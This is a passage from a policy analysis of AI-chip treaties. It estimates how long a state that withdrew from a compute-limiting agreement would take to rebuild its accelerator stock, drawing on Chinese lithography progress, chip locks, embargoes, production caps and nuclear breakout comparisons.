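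ASML had better partners than Chinese toolmakers have. Zeiss and Trumpf were world leaders before they worked on EUV, and TSMC's engineers helped ASML find faults by running real wafers. Chinese fabs have been reluctant to do the same for domestic toolmakers. In 2023, a Chinese semiconductor executive told the Financial Times that "no chip manufacturer has ever dared to activate such a machine". One missing component can also hold up everything else, so a Chinese EUV machine that needed Japanese photoresist would still be vulnerable to an embargo.

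News reports in July 2026 seemed to contradict these dates. The Information's *China Begins Mass Production of Homegrown DUV Chip Tools* reported that a state-backed company in Shanghai had started making immersion machines, with about five planned for 2026 and roughly 20 for 2027. Reuters identified the company as Shanghai Aishengna Electronic Technology Group in a story that The Standard ran as *China starts production of home grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools*. Aishengna had taken in teams from Yuliangsheng and SMEE. ASML's market value fell by about $44 billion.

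"Mass production" here means that a factory has begun building the machines in series. Five machines are about 4 per cent of the roughly 130 immersion machines that ASML delivers in a typical year, and the AI Futures Project thinks Chinese demand could exceed 100 a year. SMIC, Hua Hong and CXMT are to test the first machines on their production lines rather than use them for volume output. DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) reported at the end of July that all five had arrived and that the tests were for 28 nm chips. Aishengna has not disclosed how many wafers its machines process per hour or how accurately they align successive layers.

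Some critical parts for the machines still come from Japan, according to TrendForce's *China Reportedly Mass-Produces Immersion DUV Tools* (2026), and delays at local suppliers have slowed production. A full embargo would stop the Japanese parts, so the plan for 20 machines in 2027 depends on supplies that a state leaving an agreement could lose.

The July reports are consistent with the forecast, which assumed a 28 nm prototype in 2025 and a commercial version in about 2027, but they suggest that China is slightly ahead of that schedule. The Financial Times compared Yuliangsheng's machine to ASML's NXT:1950i. By the forecast's dates, that model shipped in 2009, six years before ASML had a 7 nm-capable model and nine years before TSMC's 7 nm production. If Aishengna's first deliveries in 2026 are equivalent to that 2009 shipment, the same intervals would give China a 7 nm-capable machine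 in 2032 and 7 nm production with it in 2035, each a year earlier than if counted from 2027.

Definitions also explain much of the disagreement with more optimistic forecasters. The bank UBS expects China to reach high-volume production of immersion machines between 2028 and 2031, according to TrendForce's *China’s DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026). A factory could produce many 28 nm machines several years before any fab used them to make 7 nm chips in quantity. Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis predicted in March 2026 that China would have fully domestic DUV machines and "pre-commercial" EUV machines by 2030. The AI Futures Project replies that ASML's EUV machines were pre-commercial from 2006 to 2019. A group of Chinese academics and executives has proposed a similar target, which includes trial operation of a fully domestic 7 nm production line. If China met it by 2030,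 large-scale use could plausibly follow in the early 2030s.

A state may be able to leave an agreement without reaching commercial scale. Suppose a domestic machine exposes 100 wafers an hour, less than a third of the rate of ASML's best machine, and works half the time. It would make about 36,500 exposures a month. If each 7 nm wafer needs 40 immersion exposures, one machine could process about 900 wafers a month and 25 could process about 23,000. By the previous section's figures, that is enough for a million H100-equivalents a year, which would take about 20,700 wafers a month at a low yield and with chips that each do a third of an H100's work.

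These inputs are invented, but they show that there would be enough of the machines planned for 2026 and 2027 to matter if they could make 7 nm chips reliably, which nobody has shown they can do. Even then, HBM might well remain the tighter limit, since China's own supply would support only about a million H100-equivalents in 2028.

### EUV in late 2026

China has a prototype EUV machine that produces light but had not made a working chip at the last report. Reuters revealed in December 2025 that a team in Shenzhen had completed it early that year. Former ASML engineers worked on it under aliases, according to TrendForce (2025), and sources told Reuters that the work would have been nearly impossible without these engineers. The builders salvaged parts from old ASML machines and bought others second-hand, so the prototype does not show that China can make those parts. The government wants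 working chips from it by 2028, but people close to the project considered 2030 more realistic.

The light source is one of the hardest parts of an EUV machine to develop. In October 2026, the Shanghai start-up Langdao Silex presented one with an output of 15 watts (Li 2026, *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*). The company says that 90 per cent of its components are Chinese and that mass production is three to five years away. ASML's production machines have sources of around 600 watts. With the same optics and photoresist, a 15-watt source would take 40 times as long to expose a wafer. A group at the Harbin Institute of Technology has reached about 100 watts with a different method, which would still take about six times as long as ASML's. A fab also needs the source to run steadily for long periods.

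Ahn Jin-ho, who studies EUV at Hanyang University in Seoul, said in The Star's *China's EUV goals not likely this decade* (2026) that China could manage a one-off demonstration but was unlikely to have a machine for high-volume manufacturing within ten years. UBS gives a similar forecast. *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) reports similar doubts from experts after the Langdao Silex announcement. Ahn suspected that China was publicising its prototypes partly to persuade the US that export controls were pointless. A Chinese DUV machine had attracted similar attention some years earlier, but Ahn had not yet heard of a fab using it for mass production.

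A state at war with its suppliers might accept an EUV machine that processed only a few wafers an hour and broke down often, though no company would buy it. The forecasts of the late 2030s do not rule that out. But a state in a hurry would probably get more computing power by putting the same money and engineers into immersion machines, which could already make 7 nm chips.

Huawei is trying to avoid needing EUV with LogicFolding, a technique that stacks two layers of processor circuits to fit more transistors into the same area of a chip made with an older process. Huawei announced in May 2026 that its autumn phone chips would be the first to use it, according to Fortune's *Huawei touts chip breakthrough to shorten gap with TSMC* (2026). The company hopes to match the transistor density of a 1.4 nm process by 2031, although its chips would still use more power and cost more to make.

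Stacking is much harder with accelerators than with phone chips because both layers have to work, and larger chips are more likely to have defects. At the defect rate in the earlier calculation, about half of all two-layer stacks of phone chips would be good, but only about 1 per cent of stacks of 800-square-millimetre chips. Accelerators also produce far more heat. Huawei does not plan to use the technique in its Ascend line until 2030. It can pursue this plan partly because American controls do not cover most of the machines that bond the layers together, and the leading suppliers of those machines are in Austria and the Netherlands. An embargo after a treaty withdrawal would presumably cover these machines too.

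## Calculating the shortfall after a withdrawal

The shortfall is the gap between the computing capacity a state would have had by staying in an agreement and the capacity it has after leaving. For a date *t* years after withdrawal, it is

S(t) = T(t) − U(t) − Q(t)

T(t) is the stock the state would have had as a member, U(t) is the part of its old unlocked stock that still works, and Q(t) is everything its own fabs have made since it left. All three are in H100-equivalents.

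This formula is the exit cost from the opening section, rearranged to make it easier to project. Q(t) covers all domestic output because T(t) already includes any chips the state would have made as a member. For the imagined state, two years after leaving, the formula gives 130,000 − 10,000 = 120,000 units. The opening section's figure was 119,400 because it included the disabled chips running at 1 per cent of their speed, which the calculations here ignore.

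The shortfall, before subtracting domestic output, is the sum of lock loss and supply loss. This section counts a locked chip as lock loss until it would have broken down, because a state under an embargo but without locks would keep running it until then. The opening section stopped counting the chip once a member would have scrapped it as out of date. Lock loss is therefore the damage that locks add to that of an embargo, and supply loss is the rest of the shortfall.

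The results below illustrate how the quantities depend on each other. They do not predict what any real state would lose, because some of the inputs are measured but others are invented round numbers.

### Case 1 (illustration): growth continues

Suppose a state has 1 million H100-equivalents, all of them locked. Epoch AI estimates that China had about twice as many at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's stock at more than 15 million.

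As a member, the state would have expanded its stock 2.5-fold each year, in line with Epoch AI's growth rate for new capacity. Chips fail at 9 per cent a year, the pessimistic rate from Meta's Llama 3 training run. After *t* years, the share of the in-treaty stock that the state has lost to the lock is

(0.91 / 2.5)^t

The table gives the results in millions of H100-equivalents, assuming that the state has no domestic output.

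| Years after exit | Stock as a member | Lock loss | Supply loss | Lock loss as share of stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 0 | 100% |
| 1 | 2.5 | 0.91 | 1.6 | 36% |
| 2 | 6.3 | 0.83 | 5.4 | 13% |
| 3 | 15.6 | 0.75 | 14.9 | 5% |

After about eight months, the state loses more capacity to the embargo than to the lock. By the third year, the embargo alone would have deprived the state of 95 per cent of the capacity it could have had, and the lock removes the remaining 5 per cent.

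These percentages understate the lock's importance. Without the lock, the state would still have about 750,000 working chips after three years, a small fraction of its in-treaty stock but enough for a very large training run.

The growth rate is uncertain because the 2.5 figure describes new capacity, while the calculation depends on the growth of the whole stock. The two are equal only if growth has been steady for a long time. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock tripled in 2025, while newly installed capacity grew 2.7-fold. If the state's stock had tripled every year, the lock's share would be 30, 9 and 3 per cent after one, two and three years. If it had grown by only 50 per cent a year, the shares would be 61, 37 and 22 per cent. The failure rate has little effect. With 2.5-fold growth, lowering it from 9 to 3 per cent raises the three-year share only from 5 to 6 per cent.

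Growth this fast could not last long, because in the third year the state would have had about as many chips as the whole world had at the start of 2026. But the loss of supply can be large even with slower growth. CFR, the think tank that published McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit*, estimates that exports of three million H200s to China in 2026 would provide more computing power than the country could produce itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. A state that gave up shipments on that scale might need several years of its own production to replace one year's imports.

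### Case 2 (illustration): the agreement caps the stock

An agreement meant to restrain AI might not allow chip stocks to grow at all. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, the governing council may limit the number of AI chips made each year. The limit should leave room to replace ageing chips and expand modestly, but prevent members from building enough production capacity to withdraw quickly.

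If the agreement holds the state's stock at 1 million units and lets the state replace only the chips that fail, T(t) is always 1 million. The next table shows how the loss divides in this case, with the lock's share at a lower failure rate for comparison.

| Years after exit | Lock loss, 9% failure | Supply loss, 9% failure | Lock loss, 3% failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91% | 9% | 97% |
| 2 | 83% | 17% | 94% |
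| 3 | 75% | 25% | 91% |
| 5 | 62% | 38% | 86% |

The lock matters for much longer here than in Case 1. An embargo alone would leave the state only 250,000 units short after three years, and adding the lock would quadruple that shortfall. Supply loss takes more than seven years to overtake lock loss. At a failure rate of 3 per cent, which is closer to the evidence for well-cooled fleets, it would take about 23 years, by which time the chips would be of little use.

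Reliable chips therefore make a lock more valuable to the other members. Accelerators seem to last, so a state that faced only an embargo could keep most of its capacity while it built fabs. If they broke down quickly, an embargo would achieve most of what a lock does within a few years.

Under the opening section's stricter count, the lock loss ends sooner, disappearing after five years if a member would have replaced every chip by then. The total shortfall is the same under both counts and stays at 1 million units until the state's own fabs begin to deliver.

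### How long recovery takes

Under a cap, the state recovers once its domestic output adds up to the stock it lost. Its fabs deliver nothing until it has completed the build time, less any work it did before leaving. After that, the stock rises by one year's output every year. So

recovery time = max(0, build time − head start) + lost stock / yearly output

The last term is the refill time. The maximum keeps the wait from becoming negative when the head start is longer than the build time.

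With a build time of three years and an output of 250,000 H100-equivalents a year, the state recovers its 1 million units in

3 + 1,000,000 / 250,000 = 7 years

If it had a three-year head start, recovery would take four years. The head start removes the period with no new chips but does not shorten the time needed to rebuild the stock of chips.

The formula slightly underestimates the recovery time because it assumes that the fab produces at its full rate from the first day. If output rises steadily from zero during the ramp, the state loses half of that period's full-rate production. A two-year ramp therefore adds one year to the recovery time.

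It also assumes that none of the new chips fail. If they do, some of each year's output goes to replacing them, and

refill time = −ln(1 − λ · C / P) / λ

where C is the lost stock, P is the yearly output and λ is the failure rate in continuous form (about 0.094 for 9 per cent a year). At 9 per cent, the refill takes five years instead of four, so the whole recovery takes eight. At 3 per cent, it takes only three or four months longer than it would without failures.

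Failures matter far more to a state with low output. At 100,000 chips a year, refilling the stock takes 10 years without failures and about 30 with a failure rate of 9 per cent. Below roughly 94,000 a year, the fabs could never restore the stock, because chips would fail as fast as they were replaced.

The same method shows how much of the delay comes from the lock. If the state faced an embargo but its old chips had no locks, and 9 per cent of its working chips failed each year, its capacity would fall to 75 per cent of the original level by the third year, when its fabs started production. It would return to the original level a year and a half later. With the lock, the state has no usable chips for three years and takes eight years to recover.

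### Three starting positions

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda, lists open questions about "breakout time", the time an actor would need to carry out a prohibited AI activity. One is how long secret chip development would take from various initial conditions. A state that has openly withdrawn does not need secrecy, but its recovery time also depends heavily on what it starts with.

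A state with no chip industry would take the longest to make up the shortfall. By the earlier estimate, a newcomer needs six to eight years to reach volume production on a new process. Replacing a million units at 250,000 a year would then take another four years, for a total of 10 to 12.

Even this assumes that foreign companies sell it the tools. In *How to Catch a GPU*, a paper on enforcing AI agreements, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) propose that members refuse by default to transfer chipmaking equipment outside the agreement. They think this would work now because so few firms make the essential equipment and components. If every supplier refused, a newcomer would have to develop its own lithography machines, and the formula would not be useful. China, which has a large chip industry and many imported tools, is not expected to make 7 nm chips in volume on domestic machines until the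 mid-2030s.

A state with fabs behind the frontier could start much sooner because its build time is close to zero, although it would still have to wait for the first wafers. Epoch AI's model of Huawei's production allows five months from starting a wafer to finishing the chip. Without foreign memory, Huawei could make about 500,000 H100-equivalents this year and 1 million in 2028. At those rates, a state would recover a stock of 1 million units in one and a half to two and a half years. A stock of 2 million, closer to China's real one, would take two and a half to four and a half years.

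These figures depend on the foreign tools continuing to work. If the other members stopped servicing them and output fell by a fifth each year from 500,000 a year, refilling a stock of 1 million would take between two and three years instead of two. If output halved every year, the fabs would never replace the whole stock.

A state's output also depends on its scarcest component:

yearly output = min(processors, memory, packaging)

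where each quantity is the number of accelerators that the supply would allow. A conservative estimate from SemiAnalysis puts the advanced capacity of China's largest contract chipmaker, SMIC, at 60,000 wafers a month in 2026. If SMIC used all of it for Huawei's accelerators, it could make tens of millions of processor dies a year. The shortage of high-bandwidth memory keeps Huawei's actual output far below that, so another processor fab would do little to shorten China's recovery.

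A state with leading fabs at home would recover fastest. By the earlier calculation, a plant like TSMC's first Arizona fab could make about 6.5 million H100-sized processors a year. If each matched an H100, the state would need two months of output to replace a million units, and about seven months in total.

No country has everything it needs to do this alone, though the US is perhaps the closest. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* points out that the US would keep TSMC's Arizona fab if a war cut it off from Taiwan. But the US also has far more chips to replace. Its share of the accelerators sold by September 2025 was about 12 million H100-equivalents, which the fab in this example would take nearly two years to produce.

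The table summarises the three positions for a capped stock of 1 million units.

| Starting position | Wait for first chips | Yearly output | Recovery time (illustrative) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No chip industry, but able to buy tools | 6–8 years | 250,000 | 10–12 years |
| Fabs behind the frontier | 5 months | 500,000 to 1 million | 1.5–2.5 years |
| Leading fabs, memory and packaging at home | 5 months | 6.5 million | 7 months |

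The production limits that Scher and colleagues propose could lengthen the two shorter times. If chips last five years and a state's fabs can make only enough to replace its own, they produce a fifth of the stock each year. Refilling the stock then takes five years, whatever its size. More generally, if fabs worldwide make only replacements,

refill time = chip life × (share of world stock / share of world production)

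A state that holds a tenth of the world's chips but makes half of the replacement chips could refill its stock in one year. The states that host the main fabs would therefore be the freest to leave, unless other members controlled the memory or the tools.

For this to work, the agreement would have to limit the fabs' capacity, because a fab that runs slowly to comply with a quota can speed up after a withdrawal. The problem would be greatest at the start of a cap. An industry that has been growing 2.5-fold a year makes 60 per cent of the stock in its latest year, which is three times the output needed to replace chips every five years. Unless members dismantled or converted about two-thirds of that capacity, the industry could rebuild the whole stock in 20 months.

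### Which inputs matter most

The next table starts from the seven-year illustration, with a capped stock of 1 million units, a three-year build time, no head start and an output of 250,000 a year. Each row changes only one of these inputs.

| Input changed | Values tried | Recovery time in years (illustrative) |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly output | 100,000 / 500,000 / 1 million | 13 / 5 / 4 |
| Build time | 2 / 5 / 8 years | 6 / 9 / 12 |
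| Head start | 1 / 2 / 3 years | 6 / 5 / 4 |
| Unlocked share of the stock | 20% / 40% | 6.2 / 5.4 |
| Failure rate of new chips | 3% / 9% | 7.3 / 8 |
| Yearly growth of the in-treaty stock | 5% / 7% / 8% | 9.3 / 12 / never |
| Smuggled chips per year | 100,000 / 200,000 | 5 / 3.9 |

Recovery time depends most on how fast the state's chip stock would have grown inside the agreement. At 5 per cent a year, recovery takes more than nine years. Above about 7.6 per cent, a state with constant output never catches up. Even the "modest expansion" that Scher and colleagues would allow could therefore determine whether a departing state ever recovers.

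The state could avoid this result by expanding its own production, but CNAS (2026) reports that even established suppliers need years to add capacity, which is why AI chip supply cannot keep up with demand this year. In Case 1, the state would have added more than 9 million units in the third year alone. To catch up, it would have to reach a similar output and then increase its stock faster than the members increase theirs.

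With a strict cap, output and build time matter most. Output matters more when the refill takes longer than the build, which happens in this example when output is below about 333,000 units a year. Doubling output from 250,000 saves two years, but doubling it again saves only one. Beyond that point, the state has much more to gain from finishing fabs sooner than from making them bigger.

Smuggling has a large effect because the chips arrive during the years when the state makes none. If smugglers brought in 200,000 chips a year, the state would have replaced 600,000 before its first fab opened. That total is well within the range of Epoch AI's estimates of what smugglers brought into China through 2025. Smugglers might find it harder to supply a state that every producer was trying to isolate, particularly if the smuggled chips had locks too.

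The result also depends on what counts as recovery. A state that left to train one forbidden model doesn't need its whole stock back. If it needs 100,000 H100-equivalents, its fabs, once built, can supply them in less than five months, so it waits about 3.4 years instead of seven. Nearly all of that time is spent building the fabs, so starting construction early helps this state more than raising output.

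Breaking the agreement's rules could take far fewer chips. Scher and colleagues propose prohibiting training runs of more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations a chip performs. They estimate that 16 H100s running at half their peak speed would take two years to reach that total. At the same efficiency, 10,000 H100s would take just over a day. The imagined state, with its 10,000 older chips, could therefore exceed the limit almost immediately after leaving.

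However, a run that barely exceeded the limit would not produce a leading model, because Scher and colleagues set the limit slightly below the scale of models near the state of the art in August 2025. A state running 100,000 H100-equivalents for 100 days could do more than 800 times as much computing as the limit allows.

### What the model leaves out

**Rented foreign computing.** The shortfall counts only chips in a state's own data centres. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* says that most frontier AI developers do not own the chips they use, and some of those chips may be abroad. If the other members ended all rentals on the day of the withdrawal, the loss would be larger. In the main illustration, a state that had rented another 500,000 units abroad would need nine years to recover instead of seven.

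The other members might still let the departing state rent some chips. The draft by Scher and colleagues does not by itself stop outsiders from renting chips in member states, where inspectors would check that nobody used them for forbidden training, though it could ban such rentals if necessary. Renting could let the departing state keep many ordinary AI services running, which would reduce its economic losses but bring it no closer to training its forbidden model.

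**Chip quality.** Two million of Huawei's Ascend 950s count as about a million H100-equivalents, but it is harder to make them work together than a million H100s. Epoch AI reports that Huawei plans systems of 8,192 linked chips, in which data sent between distant chips may have to pass through congested parts of the network. A state that had regained its old total of H100-equivalents might therefore still be unable to match its old performance on a large training run.

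A state with weaker chips does better by other measures. Huawei's output in 2028 would be nearly three times as large by memory bandwidth as by arithmetic speed. If the state mainly wanted to run existing models, its refill time could be about a third as long. However, the members' chips would also have improved. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, nearly twice as fast as its arithmetic capacity.

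**Power supply.** The disabled chips leave data centres with unused electricity, so at first the state has somewhere to put replacements. Koopmanschap and Barten give a figure of about 10 megawatts per 10,000 H100-equivalents, so disabling a million would free about 1 gigawatt. But Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia has 170 megawatts of computing equipment for 81,000 H100-equivalents. At that rate, a million replacements would need 2.1 gigawatts. The state could power fewer than half of them until it had more electricity, though newer domestic chips might need less.

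Data centres with more efficient chips would need far less power. In a study of how large a national AI project could become, Epoch AI estimated that 27 million H100-equivalents would need 7.4 gigawatts, or about 270 watts each. It also thought that power infrastructure would be harder to speed up than most other parts of the project. Money could be another limit. The Horinger data centre cost an estimated $6.4 billion, so replacing a million units at the same price per unit would cost about $79 billion, excluding any fabs.

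Better software can get more work out of the same chips. Epoch AI cites a test in which one program for running AI models produced almost five times as much text per chip as another on the same Nvidia hardware. If the state's engineers doubled the useful work per chip, they could restore the old level of service after five years instead of seven. The state would close the gap with the members only if its software improved faster than theirs.

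Research on training methods could shorten the wait further, because it reduces the computing needed for a model of a given ability. Suppose the forbidden model would take the whole million units to train at the time of withdrawal, and that this requirement halved every year. When the fabs opened three years later, training would take only 125,000 units. The state could start about five months later, 3.4 years after it withdrew. Scher and colleagues would restrict this research under the agreement, but a state that had withdrawn would be free to pursue it.

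## Preparing to leave while still a member

A state can start building fabs for civilian chips years before it leaves an agreement. While still a member, it can also switch its purchases to domestic accelerators and store unlocked chips and spare parts, then announce its withdrawal when it is ready. In the previous section's main illustration, a three-year head start cut the recovery time from seven years to four.

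*Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) lists four things besides market share that determine a supplier's power: how much it costs customers to switch, how long a substitute takes to qualify, how large inventories are and how long new capacity takes to build. A member can improve its position on all four while it is still importing. Each step also has an innocent explanation, since many governments want a chip industry and some protection against shortages whether or not they plan to leave an agreement.

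### Notice periods and breakout time

Article X of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) gives members the right to withdraw if they decide that extraordinary events have jeopardised their supreme interests. The official text, UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, requires a departing member to notify the other parties and the UN Security Council "three months in advance" and to describe those events. Article XV of a draft AI treaty on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* has similar wording but requires 12 months' notice, as do Scher and colleagues.

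Both periods are short compared with the time needed to build a fab. The table uses the build times estimated earlier to show how much of the work a state would have to finish before giving notice if it wanted its own accelerators in volume production on the day it left.

| Starting position | Build time | Work needed before 3 months' notice | Work needed before 12 months' notice |
|---|---|---|---|
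| Known process, cleanroom already built | 1–2 years | 0.75–1.75 years | 0–1 year |
| Known process, new fab | 2–5 years | 1.75–4.75 years | 1–4 years |
| New process, newcomer | 6–8 years | 5.75–7.75 years | 5–7 years |

Under a 12-month withdrawal clause, a state with a suitable cleanroom might not need to start preparing before it gives notice. Other states would have to spend years building while still members, so the agreement depends on whether the other members notice and what they can do about it.

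A long notice period can help the departing state. If deliveries continued, the imagined state would receive another 30,000 H100-equivalents during a 12-month notice period. Those chips would have locks, but any memory, tools and spare parts it imported that year would not. The other members could end deliveries as soon as a state gave notice, but then a state would have good reason to stock up beforehand or leave without notice.

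Article XV of the draft treaty addresses this by requiring the departing state, during the 12 months, to hand over its chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment or permanently disable them under supervision. A state that complied would lose its whole head start. But a government that had spent years preparing would be unlikely to comply unless it feared the "Protective Actions" that the draft allows against any state, member or not, that seems to be developing superintelligence.

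Nuclear negotiators measure this kind of preparation by breakout time, which is how long a state would need to produce enough fissile material for one bomb. Analysts often take that amount to be 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran’s Nuclear Program* (2020) traces how Iran's breakout time changed. It was two to three months before an interim deal in 2013. The full deal of 2015 raised it to about 12 months by capping enrichment at 3.67 per cent, the uranium stockpile at 300 kilograms and the number of working centrifuges at 5,060. By June 2020, after the United States had left the deal and Iran had begun to exceed the limits, estimates had fallen to between three and six months.

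A state can do most of the work needed for a bomb within a civilian programme. Enriching uranium to 20 per cent takes about 90 per cent of the effort needed to reach weapons grade, so Iran's stock of 20 per cent material greatly shortened its breakout time before the deal. A state with a fab for phone chips has a similar advantage in making accelerators. It already has the cleanroom, tools and trained staff, and mainly lacks a new set of masks, high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and a packaging line.

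Breakout time can also shrink without any violation. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Can Iran Gain Nuclear Weapons Capability While Complying with the Deal?* calculated that, from the deal's thirteenth year, Iran could be about 10 weeks from breakout without having broken any promise. An AI agreement whose limits on fabs expired after a fixed term would have the same weakness.

The equivalent for a chip agreement is the time from withdrawal until the state has enough working chips for the forbidden training run. If its unlocked chips are too few,

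breakout time = max(0, build time − head start) + (chips needed − unlocked chips held) / yearly output

Suppose that the run needs 100,000 H100-equivalents, the fabs take three years to build, and they will then make 250,000 a year. Without preparation, the state breaks out after 3.4 years. With a two-year head start and 40,000 unlocked chips stockpiled, it needs about 15 months. If it has stockpiled all 100,000, it can start the run at once.

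Thielmann (2014) thought the usual definition of nuclear breakout too narrow, because a state gains little from a single bomb. He proposed also estimating "effective breakout", which USIP's *Iran's Effective Breakout* describes as the time needed to build a credible arsenal. For chips, the closest equivalent is the time needed to replace the whole lost stock. A state that wants only one model can break out long before it has replaced that stock.

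Breakout time measures what a state could do, which may be very different from what it intends. Iran's breakout time fell sharply in 2019 and 2020, yet the US State Department did not find that Iran had decided to build a bomb. Many members of a chip agreement would have short breakout times simply because they had chip industries, and other members could not treat every one of them as about to leave.

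### Building fabs under the agreement

The notes to Article VI of the book's draft treaty raise the possibility of a state that joins, builds an AI chip supply chain and then withdraws. Under the draft, members can therefore normally expect approval to buy AI chips from each other, but not the equipment for making them, on the grounds that chips last only a few years and the equipment can produce them for many more. The evidence on chip lifespans suggests that "a few years" is too short, but the distinction is still sound. A fab that makes 250,000 accelerators a year produces as many in four years as a single shipment of a million, and can then continue producing more.

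Article VI would have inspectors monitor chip production. The drafters suggest starting with HBM, processor fabrication and the later stages of packaging, testing and server assembly, as well as key inputs such as EUV lithography machines. They think this is feasible because so few plants are involved. Most AI chips, for example, come from versions of TSMC's 5 nm process, which probably only two or three plants can run. The inputs would also need to include immersion DUV machines, since China makes all its advanced chips with them.

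How much warning the other members get depends on what they notice first. TSMC built its first Arizona fab openly, so the project's dates roughly indicate how much warning each stage would give.

| First sign | Date in Arizona | Time left before volume production |
|---|---|---|
| Announcement | May 2020 | 4.5 years |
| Start of construction | 2021 | 3–4 years |
| Arrival of the first tools | December 2022 | 2 years |
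| Volume production | Late 2024 | None |

A state preparing to leave could hardly hide a building site as large as a fab's or a plant that used as much electricity as a small city, but it could more easily hide what the fab was for. The drafters point out that inspectors can easily tell an AI accelerator from a phone chip by its large memory capacity and its circuits for multiplying matrices. But a government could make only phone chips at the fab until the day it withdrew, and inspectors would find nothing wrong. If it switched to accelerators before withdrawing, inspectors would have at most about five months' warning, because a wafer takes roughly that long to become a finished accelerator.

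HBM is a better sign of a state's plans, because few products other than accelerators use it in large quantities. A member that built far more HBM capacity than its declared accelerator production required would need to explain why. China's shortage of HBM suggests that intervening in HBM supply would also be effective.

Monitoring therefore works best together with a limit on capacity, such as the production cap that Scher and colleagues propose. They would also judge transfers of chipmaking tools partly by the risk that the receiving state might withdraw. Refusing a transfer could stop a project when a company orders its tools, two years or more before production. Article VIII of the book's draft treaty also lets the treaty's agency monitor or ban research on better ways of fabricating AI chips and on more efficient chip designs. A newcomer that needed its own fabrication process would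 then find it harder to develop one before withdrawing.

A capacity limit would be less effective against a small state. The imagined state could replace its yearly imports with a pilot line that makes about 200 wafers a month and might fit inside an existing research centre. Inspectors would have to look for small lines as well as large fabs.

States have strong reasons to refuse such limits. The same fabs make chips for phones, cars and weapons, and inspectors who can identify an accelerator might also learn a company's trade secrets. A freeze on new fabs would also favour the states that already had them. A similar problem arose with the NPT, whose Article IV recognises an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and commits members to the fullest possible exchange of equipment. If states without fabs won an equivalent clause for chips, it would protect the kind of preparation the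 limit was meant to prevent.

The notes to Article VI mention a ban on all new AI chips as an alternative. Inspectors would then not have to tell permitted accelerators from forbidden ones, but they would still have to check that fabs had closed or were making only other chips. The world would also lose the permitted uses of new accelerators.

### Switching to domestic chips

A state that already has fabs can prepare by changing what it buys, as China has been doing under export controls. According to The Decoder's *Chinese chipmakers now control 41 percent of China's AI accelerator market*, which cites the market research firm IDC, companies shipped roughly 4 million accelerator cards in China in 2025. Nvidia supplied about 2.2 million, or 55 per cent, and Chinese companies supplied 1.65 million. Of the Chinese companies' cards, Huawei made 812,000, Alibaba's T-Head 265,000, and Cambricon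 and Baidu's Kunlunxin 116,000 each. IDC's figure for Huawei is close to Epoch AI's production estimate of 800,000.

Government pressure is part of the reason. Khaleej Times' *Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half of local market* (2026) reports that Beijing has been pushing agencies and companies to adopt domestic chips. TrendForce describes a plan to spend about $294 billion on data centres over five years, with domestic companies expected to supply at least 80 per cent of the core technology. It also cites the investment bank Bernstein's forecast that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market will fall to about 8 per cent in 2026 while Huawei's passes 50 per cent. DIGITIMES's *Government policies drive China's chip autonomy* forecasts that Chinese companies will ship 2.12 million high-end accelerators this year, 136 per cent more than in 2025. That implies they shipped only about 900,000 last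 year, little more than half of IDC's total, presumably because DIGITIMES leaves out weaker chips.

Market shares are an imperfect guide to computing capacity because some cards are far more powerful than others, but they give a sense of how quickly a member could escape its locks. If 41 per cent of a state's new capacity were domestic and its stock grew 2.5-fold a year, imported chips would still make up 66 per cent of the stock after two years. If the domestic share were 80 per cent, they would make up 33 per cent.

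The other members would easily notice, since market researchers can already count these chips without inspection rights. Buying from domestic companies is not a violation, though. An agreement could require locks on domestic chips too, but the home government might order the manufacturer to remove them. Aarne and Petrie suggest that rival blocs could make parts of each other's security hardware. Each bloc would produce the tamper-proof enclosures for the other's chips, so neither would have a reason to leave a weakness in them. Another of their designs passes data through two security processors, one from each bloc, and locks the device if the outputs differ.

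This could secure the chips that a member uses while it belongs to the agreement. It would do little about chips that a state made after leaving, because the state could omit the foreign enclosure or processor. To restrict new production, members would have to divide up something that an accelerator cannot work without, such as lithography, memory or the processor itself.

The supply chain is already divided in this way between companies and countries. Belfield, in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, finds that many steps have only one to three suppliers, while each of the goods that nuclear exporters control has 6 to 59. But most of the essential suppliers are in the United States or allied countries, so those countries could do great harm to China's industry if China left an agreement, while China could do much less to theirs if the United States left. The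 division would constrain both sides only if China became the sole supplier for some essential step and the United States and its allies closed their own plants for it.

A properly divided supply chain would give very early warning, because a state that wanted to become independent would have to recreate a whole industry. China has worked for more than two decades on lithography, which is only one part of that industry, and still depends on foreign machines. But such work would also have commercial uses, so the other members might spend years arguing about whether it was a threat.

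Governments could reasonably consider this too dangerous. Each bloc could shut down the other's chip industry during an unrelated dispute, and an earthquake or a war at one site could stop production everywhere. China is moving in the opposite direction by making its fabs buy more domestic equipment.

### Hoarding chips and parts

Locked chips are of no use to a state after it leaves the agreement, so a state preparing to withdraw would try to stockpile unlocked accelerators and parts that have no lock, such as processor dies, memory and spares for its fabs.

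Huawei has shown how useful stockpiling parts can be. US restrictions prevented it from openly ordering advanced processors from TSMC, so it reportedly obtained dies through front companies. It combined them with stockpiled foreign HBM to make the Ascend 910C. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce 430,000 of these chips this year. Each needs two dies, for a total of 860,000, though not all of those came from TSMC. Stockpiling has delayed the full effect of the December 2024 controls on HBM by up to two years.

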